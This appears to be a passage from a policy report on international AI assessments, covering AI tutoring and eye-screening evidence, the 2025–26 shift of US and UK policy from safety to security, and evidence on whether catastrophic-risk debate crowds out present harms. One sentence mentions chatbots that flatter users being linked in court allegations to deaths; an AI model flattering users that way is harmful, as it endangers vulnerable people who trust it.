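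Benefits also have well-funded advocates. The leading AI companies together earn revenue at a rate of more than $70 billion a year, according to the UN panel, and they have a strong incentive to publicise what their products do well. If an assessment has limited space, independent experts may add more by writing about what companies are least likely to publish.

Another worry is that covering benefits could bring companies' claims into the assessment. The UN panel warns of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about what AI can do, and advises caution with headline figures on adoption. Supporters of joint assessment can reply that such claims go unchallenged when experts ignore benefits. Whether an expert panel can report benefits without promoting them can be partly tested by checking two of the UN panel's main examples against the original studies.

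### The tutoring trial in Türkiye

The UN panel devotes a box to a trial of AI tutors in mathematics. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describe how they tested OpenAI's GPT-4 model with nearly a thousand high school students. The trial took place in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions per class, each with the same three steps:

1. A teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board.
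2. Students worked on practice problems. Some classes had only books and notes. Others had an ordinary chatbot similar to ChatGPT, or a guided tutor built on the same model. The guided tutor's instructions contained the teachers' solutions and common student mistakes, and told the model to give hints without revealing the answer.
3. All students sat an exam without books or laptops, on problems very similar to those they had practised.

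*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the scores behind the percentages. The figures below are out of 1, and the comparisons control for students' previous grades and other differences.

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.42 (48% higher) | 0.27 (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 0.65 (127% higher) | 0.32 (no significant difference) |

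The UN panel reports the 48% and 127% figures correctly. It also writes that students who relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse when "later assessed", which suggested weaker long-term skills. But students took the exam at the end of the same session, so the researchers did not measure what they remembered weeks later.

In the box's heading, the panel promises "durable learning" from well-designed tutoring, and in the text it explains that the guided tutor reduced the negative effects. It does not mention that students with the guided tutor did no better in the exam than students with books. The guided-tutor students had a large advantage in practice, but it disappeared once they had to work alone.

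The panel uses the phrase "illusion of competence" for students who relied on the ordinary chatbot, but Bastani and colleagues found a similar illusion in both groups. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had done worse, and students with the guided tutor believed they had done significantly better than they had.

The researchers found that the ordinary chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its mistakes did not seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores. Students often asked for the solution and skipped the thinking. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so a repeat of the trial would probably produce higher practice scores but not necessarily better exam results.

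Other researchers have measured real learning gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 participants in which people who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against less than 2% for people with no help. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026), researchers combined AI with mentoring for disadvantaged students and barred the system from supplying answers. They concluded that its value may depend less on the model than on the teaching design and the rules around it. The wider literature therefore gives stronger support than the Türkiye trial alone to the UN panel's general conclusion that design matters more than access.

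The trial also supports assessing benefits and risks together. A company could advertise the 48% and a critic could cite the 17%, though both figures describe the same students on the same day. A school authority needs both to see that the chatbot helped students with the exercise but hindered their learning.

### Eye screening in India

The UN panel's main healthcare example is software that screens people in India for diabetic eye disease. The panel credits this software, combined with follow-up care, with saving thousands from preventable blindness.

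The panel's figure of over 600,000 people screened comes from *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which studied a system that Google and Verily run with Aravind Eye Hospitals in Tamil Nadu. The researchers compared the software's results with eye specialists' judgements of photographs from 4,537 patients. The software recognised 97% of the severe cases and graded the other four as moderate, which still led to a referral. From these results, the researchers estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019.

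They did not measure how many of these people received treatment or kept their sight. The UN panel's claim of "thousands" is plausible, because about half of untreated eyes with the most advanced form of the disease go blind within five years, and treatment greatly reduces that risk. But the claim assumes that most patients went to the clinic and that nobody would have found their disease otherwise.

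That second assumption is doubtful for some of them. At the hospitals, ophthalmologists examined every patient anyway, and at the local vision centres they reviewed cases remotely. The software probably added most at the diabetes clinics, where patients had no full eye examination.

The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only photographs on which all three specialists agreed, which removes some hard cases. Google and Verily employ several of the researchers. This is no reason to reject the results, but it shows how much the evidence on benefits depends on the companies that sell the tools. The researchers recommend that all makers of medical AI publish such checks.

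The panel's point about follow-up care is sensible, since a referral cannot save anyone's sight without treatment. Brant and colleagues describe the network but do not compare it with a place that lacks one. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) gives some idea of how much the setting matters. Field workers went from house to house in 20 regions of India with handheld cameras and used another supplier's software, which had been developed on photographs taken through dilated pupils. It found about 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only about 30% of the eyes it flagged needed one. The percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable because the software and the definitions of disease differed. But a health minister should not expect the same kind of software to perform as well in a village without a clinic as it did in Tamil Nadu.

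In both examples the UN panel's summary is more favourable than the study behind it. Two cases are too few to establish a bias towards optimism, and the panel sometimes overstates risks too. Its executive summary links chatbots that flatter their users to "documented deaths", while its detailed findings present the connection mostly as an allegation in court cases. Short summaries tend to omit qualifications about both benefits and risks.

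### Why benefits and risks do not add up

Researchers can run trials of an AI tutor or screening tool because people already use it and the results appear quickly. Trials are much less useful for detecting rare harms. If none of a trial's 1,000 participants suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still about 3 in 1,000. Among a billion users, that rate would mean up to about three million people harmed.

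A catastrophe that has never happened has no measurable rate, so assessors have to rely on laboratory tests, theory and expert forecasts. If they accepted only the kind of evidence that trials provide, they would include the eye-screening tool and leave out loss of control over AI, regardless of its real probability. They would also leave out the most ambitious promises, such as AI that cures most diseases, for which the evidence is just as speculative.

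An example shows why benefits and risks cannot be reduced to a net total. Suppose an AI system saves 5,000 lives a year and carries some annual chance of an accident that kills ten million people. The expected deaths equal the lives saved if that chance is 1 in 2,000. If some experts put it at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 100,000, they will disagree about whether the system does more good than harm, even if they agree about the benefits.

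The OECD tried to put risks and benefits on a common scale by surveying its expert group. It reports that members rated 43 risks and 21 benefits from 0 to 10 for how important it was that governments focus on them. They were asked to consider both the size of an effect and its probability. They also rated how much a group of like-minded governments could do about each item.

The method can compare an eye disease with a cyberattack only as priorities for attention. A risk scored 8 does not necessarily outweigh a benefit scored 6, because the scores do not measure lives, money or rights. The experts rated risks as somewhat more important overall, and some suspected that people find it easier to think about familiar subjects such as safety.

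Adding benefits and risks into a single total hides who gains and who loses. One participant argued that governments should introduce AI once there is general agreement, collect the large gains quickly and then accommodate everyone else. Another urged the group to consider that the Global South has very different needs. Economists can estimate a policy's total effect, but they cannot prove that one group's gain justifies another's loss.

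Net judgements are more realistic for a single use in a single place. A school can compare practice scores with exam scores, and a hospital can weigh the cases it catches against unnecessary referrals. In the Tamil Nadu sample, about half of the patients whom the software graded as severe did not have severe disease, and the hospitals can count these errors.

### What "balanced" can mean

People who ask for a balanced assessment may want different things:

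- Equal space means as many pages or items for benefits as for risks. The OECD's lists of ten benefits and ten risks have this form, though only because the group cut both to the same length.
- Equal standards of evidence mean that authors ask the same questions of a promised cure as of a feared attack, and let the length of each discussion vary.
- A net judgement is a conclusion about whether the gains outweigh the harms.

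The UN panel's definition rules out undue bias in either direction, which amounts to equal standards for benefits and risks. The panel does not give them equal space. It devotes one of its seven domains mainly to useful applications and three mainly to security risks, threats to rights, and harm to individuals and cultures. It also reaches no net judgement. Its members come closest when they write that the benefits of general-purpose AI are "real but conditional" on policy and institutions, while its harms fall on specific populations.

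A net judgement would also be hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate, which forbids it to prescribe policy. Deciding whether better lessons for many children justify serious harm to a few requires choosing how much weight to give each, and governments are accountable for that choice in a way that scientists are not.

The panel most clearly applies the same standard to benefits and risks in its list of evidence gaps. There it declines to conclude that AI will raise productivity across whole economies, or to say how much AI helps private groups make biological weapons. The tutoring and eye-screening examples fall short of that standard. For each benefit, the panel could state what researchers measured, what they compared it with and how long they followed participants.

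An assessment can apply equal standards without covering benefits. Bengio's 2025 chapter on privacy, for example, met them by reporting the lack of evidence for widespread violations alongside the dangers. But a report on risks can be balanced in this sense and still omit half of the evidence a minister needs for a decision.

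## The turn by governments toward innovation and security since 2025

People who want assessments to cover benefits as well as risks ask for good evidence on both. Since early 2025, the United States has argued that governments talk too much about AI risk and should focus on the risks that threaten national security. The UK adopted the focus on national security, and France made a milder version of the argument that governments talk too much about risk. International assessments depend on these governments, which nominate experts, lend staff and decide whether to endorse the results.

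### The reasons behind the turn

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that small firms would suffer most. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so a rule that costs every developer $2 million a year barely affects a company with billions in revenue, while a start-up with $3 million may close. Vance's own example was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He said that small firms face endless legal bills or the risk of huge fines under it, and that some block European users.

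He also argued that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules often dominate the market already, so a government should ask whether a rule would serve the public or the company.

On security, Vance said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American models and chips from theft. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a vision of permissionless innovation, in which people may build and sell new technology without first asking for approval.

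Vance said that "focus matters" and wanted the focus to be on opportunity, though he did not ask governments to forget about safety. Bengio's team makes a similar point about its own scope, but does not share his focus on opportunity.

His suspicion of the incumbents has some support. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the two companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols. But his argument is about regulation, and an assessment costs start-ups nothing. A government that suspects the big laboratories of exaggerating the danger has good reason to want a report from outside experts.

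Vance's claim that talk of safety slows adoption is weaker, and the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 counts against it. The plan attributes slow adoption in fields such as healthcare to distrust, poor understanding, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Only the point about regulation supports Vance. A hospital that distrusts AI because nobody has explained how it fails needs more public evidence about risk.

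The security argument is strongest as a guide for government laboratories, which have secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that companies lack. But it suits an international assessment poorly, because assessors work from published research and China is among the countries that nominate advisers to the Safety Report. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with adversaries has less reason to share its findings with them.

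### What governments signed in Paris

France had moved the summits away from safety before Vance spoke. Laura Caroli writes in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that President Emmanuel Macron wanted a mood of optimism and investment. His government announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. France also invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas the UK had capped Bletchley at 100 people.

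Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the leaders' statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Their priorities included wider access to AI, good effects on work, sustainability, and innovation without market concentration. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, planned a network of observatories to study jobs, and reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN scientific panel. On safety, they mostly praised the earlier summits.

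Paris brought less talk of frontier risk and more of the subjects that unions and campaigners had found missing at Bletchley. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a comment by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats. People worried about those threats were dismayed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

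The US and the UK both refused to sign the declaration for nearly opposite reasons, though headlines reported the refusals together. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, Baroness Twycross, a British minister, repeated the government's reason almost word for word in a letter answering a question from the House of Lords, without identifying a passage it objected to (Twycross, 2025). She added that the UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had no general objection to the environment as a subject.

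The US government gave no official reason, as the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted. The Indian news site The Wire cited a Financial Times report, based on an unnamed official, that the language on international collaboration and multilateralism had deterred the Americans. CSIS also mentions reported objections to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This evidence is second-hand, but American policy in the following months was consistent with it.

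### Two safety institutes change their names

Three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

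Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is only partly right. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute's stated goal in 2023 was to explore all the risks, including social harms. The institute had also run the demonstration of class bias at Bletchley. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" and that other experts feared a pivot from safety to national security.

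Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that his department handled bias elsewhere, through a funding competition for fairness research and its work on AI assurance. The UK had defended the Bletchley agenda by pointing to the same division of labour. The British turn to security kept loss of control on the agenda. Kyle justified this by citing the 2025 Safety Report, which, he wrote, had warned him that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

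On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to evaluate adversaries' AI systems, and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

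Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie is right about the testing, since the centre still evaluates models for dangerous capabilities. Carvao describes its purpose better, because the centre must also defend American firms against foreign rules, which gives it a stake in the results of its tests.

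The word "demonstrable" could affect assessments more than the new name. If the centre tests only for dangers that are already demonstrable, it will produce little evidence about the still uncertain ones, which are the Safety Report's focus.

### What the US plan removed and what it kept

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). Officials instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to manage AI risks.

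CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. That part of the instruction therefore mainly signalled to officials and researchers which subjects were unwelcome.

Bias remained on the American agenda, but the term now referred to ideological bias. Vance had complained in Paris about image generators that showed George Washington as black. The plan limits federal purchases of language models to those free from "top-down ideological bias", and it asks CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Researchers could test for such bias much as they test for bias by class or race. The 2025 Safety Report's chapter on bias also covered political opinion, so a government with these priorities could have used it.

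The plan also takes up several concerns of AI safety researchers. It acknowledged that experts poorly understand the inner workings of frontier AI, and it proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model gives a particular answer) and on ways to control AI systems. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also asked statistical agencies to study AI's effects on jobs and proposed a research hub that would publish regular analyses. The administration said it expected AI to help workers, but it still wanted data on whether AI was displacing them.

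It was less favourable to international bodies. CSET's summary describes instructions to counter Chinese influence in organisations such as the UN and to promote American approaches there.

### Refusals and votes in 2026

The United States declined to back the second Safety Report in February 2026. Bengio confirmed this and said that American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce, whose name appears on the 2025 edition, did not explain the decision.

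The Americans may have disliked the content, or they may have been withdrawing from international efforts in general, as they had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The second explanation seems more likely, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* endorses no particular policy, so taking part commits a government to very little.

That same month the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly had created the panel in August 2025 without a vote.

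The panel went ahead despite the vote. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, its report informed the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, to which the UN invited all 193 member states. American opposition matters more after publication, because officials in Washington have little reason to cite a report that the administration rejected in advance, and the companies that build most frontier models are American.

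Safety was also no longer the leading theme of the AI summits. At the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, secure and trusted AI was one of seven themes, which also included access, skills, science and economic growth. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, the UK and China. The United States signed this broad, voluntary statement in the same month that it refused to back two scientific bodies. According to Lawfare, the G7 had also shifted from growing concern about safety to messages about prosperity.

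### Safety returns in part

In September 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the stance of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Four days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies.

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The Accord is not specifically about machines that surpass humans, because "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. An executive order issued the same day told agencies to use the term but left the legal definition unchanged.

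The government's testing body meanwhile became less politically independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A day later, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that the centre had no head. Assessors cannot run the tests themselves, so they use the results that government institutes publish. If the White House supervises the testers, assessors will have to ask whether it also influences which results the testers publish.

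In November, six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In early December, the White House set dates for carrying out the Accord. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in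 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The safety measures that have returned are mostly the kind discussed at Bletchley, such as tests of powerful models, audits and incident alerts. The reported commitments in the Accord and the Paris Call do not cover hiring software or data centres' water use. None of the three initiatives gives an assessment a new mandate, and all came too late to affect the reports published in 2026. Guterres's call could matter most, because diplomats negotiating a framework will need an agreed account of the risks, and the UN panel's 2027 report is due within the year he set.

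### Effects on the assessments themselves

Some effects of this turn are clear. The US Department of Commerce is named on the 2025 Safety Report but did not back the 2026 edition. The UN panel took office despite a US vote against it.

The forewords also changed, but this is weak evidence of the turn. French and British ministers wrote the one for the 2025 edition, and India's minister for electronics and information technology wrote the one for 2026. This fits the summit calendar, since France and India were the next hosts. The French and British foreword also used the language of opportunity, and it came out about two weeks before Vance spoke.

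Governments took the word "safety" out of the names of two institutes and of the summits, but Bengio's team kept it in the title of its 2026 report. The UN panel shows no sign of having narrowed its subjects to suit the American administration. It covered bias, the environment and human rights, all of which the administration had treated with suspicion.

### Whether the 2026 narrowing was political

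A critic could still argue that politics explains why Bengio's team dropped the Safety Report's chapter on bias and its coverage of the environment. The team began planning in February 2025, the month of Vance's speech and of the British announcement that the AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. The institute also supplies part of the report's secretariat, together with Mila.

If the team had been following either government, the list of chapters should match that government's preferences, and it does so only in places:

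| Subject | American and British positions in 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | outside the British institute's focus; US plan deletes references to diversity, equity and inclusion | chapter dropped |
| Environment | US plan deletes references to climate change | chapter dropped |
| Misinformation | US plan deletes references to it | chapter on influence and manipulation kept and lengthened |
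| Jobs | Vance expects AI to help workers, not replace them; US plan orders studies | chapter kept but shortened |
| Market concentration | Vance warns against domination by "massive players" | chapter dropped |
| Loss of control | Kyle cites it as a reason for the British institute's work | chapter kept |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | priority for both governments | chapters kept |

American preferences do not explain the list well. A team that wanted to please Washington would probably not have expanded its treatment of manipulation, and Vance's complaint about dominant companies was a reason to keep the chapter on market concentration. The Action Plan came out only in late July, when the planning phase was ending. If the team did try to win American support, it failed, and the record would look the same if it had never tried.

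British preferences are a better explanation, because the team kept all the priorities the institute had listed. But it also kept jobs as a topic and added a chapter on human autonomy, and neither is on the institute's list of security risks. Government nominees also had no final say over the content.

Some of the reasons Bengio gave (consultation, uncertainty at the frontier and the wish to complement other assessments) are more convincing than others. The plan to complement the UN panel was more reasonable than it might look, since the Paris signatories had publicly recommitted to creating that panel just as planning began. Readers cannot check the claim about consultation without knowing whom the team consulted. If the team consulted British officials and they asked for a tighter focus, the narrowing was partly political, even though nobody ordered it.

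Another possible explanation is Bengio's own priorities as chair. He had argued since 2023 that governments were neglecting extreme risks, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. He had full control of the content and might well have chosen this focus in any political climate. His priorities and the wish for a shorter report probably explain more of the change than pressure from the US or UK government. A published record of the consultation, naming who proposed cutting each chapter, would show whether that is right.

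## Does attention to catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Bengio's concern with extreme risks probably helped push the chapters on bias, privacy and the environment out of the 2026 Safety Report. Critics had warned of this kind of loss since 2023. That June, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes this line and disputes it. Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The signatories of the open letter to Rishi Sunak made a similar complaint about the Bletchley summit.

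The argument has three premises:

1. Attention and money for AI risks are limited.
2. Catastrophic risk takes a large share of them.
3. Present harms lose what catastrophic risk gains.

All three claims are empirical, so evidence can count for or against them. The word "distract" adds a value judgement that present harms deserved the attention more. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk matters most could accept all three claims and welcome the shift in attention.

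### What the critics assume

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from press articles and opinion pieces. They found that critics blame talk of existential risk for four things: hype and investment, the dominance of technology executives in policy debates, companies' habit of steering discussion towards the future, and bills about systems that do not exist yet. For each, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it draws effort away from present harms.

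Several of the claims are weak on causation. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than attention to catastrophic risk. Technology executives owe their influence mainly to the power and money they already had. On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

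These examples are few and mostly American, and one is out of date. The authors cited President Biden's executive order on AI because it addressed bias and job losses, but President Trump has since rescinded it. Work on bias lost official support in the United States in 2025, but the administration also wanted less talk of AI safety. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group with an interest in the answer.

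The authors accept that some distraction is possible, because the two concerns can call for different measures. For instance, removing biased and toxic text from training data may do little to prevent loss of control. But they doubt that attention to one concern always takes attention from the other, and the Safety Report is evidence for their view. Governments commissioned it at a summit about frontier risks, and its first full edition had chapters on bias and copyright. Without the worry about catastrophe, the report would probably not exist.

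### Experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. The study consisted of three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

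Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

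The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and results below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. The adjusted p-values account for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

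| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | first, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
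| Impact if they occur | second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the distraction argument predicts. It narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The article's title is more definite than these results, but in the text Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that debate about long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

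The ratings also count against the second premise, at least for public opinion. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Campaigners have noticed a similar pattern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

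People who rate risks on a scale can give both bias and extinction a ten, but a conference organiser with one free session has to choose between them. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures, which come closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Their participants also read a few headlines once, and none had a budget to divide or a report to plan.

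Research on climate change suggests that people can stay worried about a problem while paying less attention to it. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that worry about a new threat reduces worry about an old one. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents before and during the pandemic and found little sign that their concern about the climate had fallen. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's worries, cites some evidence that attention to climate news fell in the same period. Attention matters more for an assessment, because an assessment can drop a subject that the public still worries about.

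### Space in the news

News coverage is a better test of the second premise than opinion surveys because newspapers have limited space and readers have limited time. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) identified 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that mentioned a negative effect of AI. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort the harms into categories, and an article could fall into more than one.

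| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risk. The existential risk figure probably understates coverage of catastrophic risk, because the researchers counted instructions for biological weapons under content safety. GPT-4o also clearly misclassified about 15% of a test sample, and paywalls and missing pages kept the team from reading most of the articles it found. The sample ends long before Anthropic and OpenAI issued their safety warnings in 2026, so the share for existential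 risk may be higher now.

Crowding out looks most plausible for the environment. Existential risk received almost four times as much coverage, and even left-leaning outlets, which wrote more about the environment than right-leaning ones, gave it much less space than extinction. But jobs and political manipulation received far more coverage than either, so they are more likely to have displaced stories about data centres, if anything did.

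A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared 12,385 articles from six countries using a different list of risks. Misuse accounted for 31% to 39% of the articles, depending on the country. The category that includes dangerous capabilities and loss of control never accounted for much more than a fifth, and it also covers ordinary failures, such as chatbots with weak safeguards.

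Neither study follows the shares from month to month. Researchers could test the third premise more directly by checking whether stories about bias became rarer when coverage of extinction surged in the spring of 2023.

### Research and money

Evidence about research and funding is thinner. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), safety and reliability made up 16% of AI companies' papers and 12% of academic ones. The difference is modest, and the category is much wider than catastrophic risk. Work on ethics and bias in generative AI accounts for a much larger share of citations to academic research than of citations to company research. Money and effort may therefore come from several pools, which weakens the first premise. For example, if Anthropic spent less on controlling its models, the savings would not go to a university group that studies biased hiring software.

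Charitable grants also provide little evidence that attention to catastrophic risk draws money away from work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction were widely reported, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an anti-bias group, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in its 2021 grant. Nobody knows what the group would have received if the public had never heard of extinction risk, and the same uncertainty affects any comparison of budgets.

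Government institutes are a better place to look for a trade-off, because a single director divides a fixed staff among topics. The British institute dropped bias from its work in 2025 while it added a team on criminal misuse. But a fair comparison should also count the fairness research that Peter Kyle said his department was funding elsewhere.

### What 272 experts put first

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that experts do not separate catastrophic risks from present harms as neatly as the distraction argument does. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote.

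For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, they rated these risks as the most severe:

- AI with dangerous capabilities, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe
- competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems, 16.6%
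- weapons and cyberattacks, 21.0%
- the concentration of power, 18.0%
- false information, 12.8%

The average severity scores of these five differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so the order means little. When the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures, they now gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe, the same as dangerous capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%. Assessors who chose subjects by these estimates would have no reason to cover weapons but not environmental harm.

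The definition of catastrophe explains part of this. It includes more than a million deaths and also financial losses above $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of annual world output. AI could plausibly cause losses on that scale through energy use or unemployment without killing anyone. The experts also rated only their own fields, so different people judged environmental and weapons risks, and specialists may be especially worried about the risks they study. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts, and that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

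Each expert on the panel also had to name the three risks that worried them most, a choice that Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales did not require. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% of the experts chose them, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if everyone had picked at random. An assessment team that asks experts which few subjects to keep should therefore expect scattered answers, and the final choice will depend heavily on who makes it.

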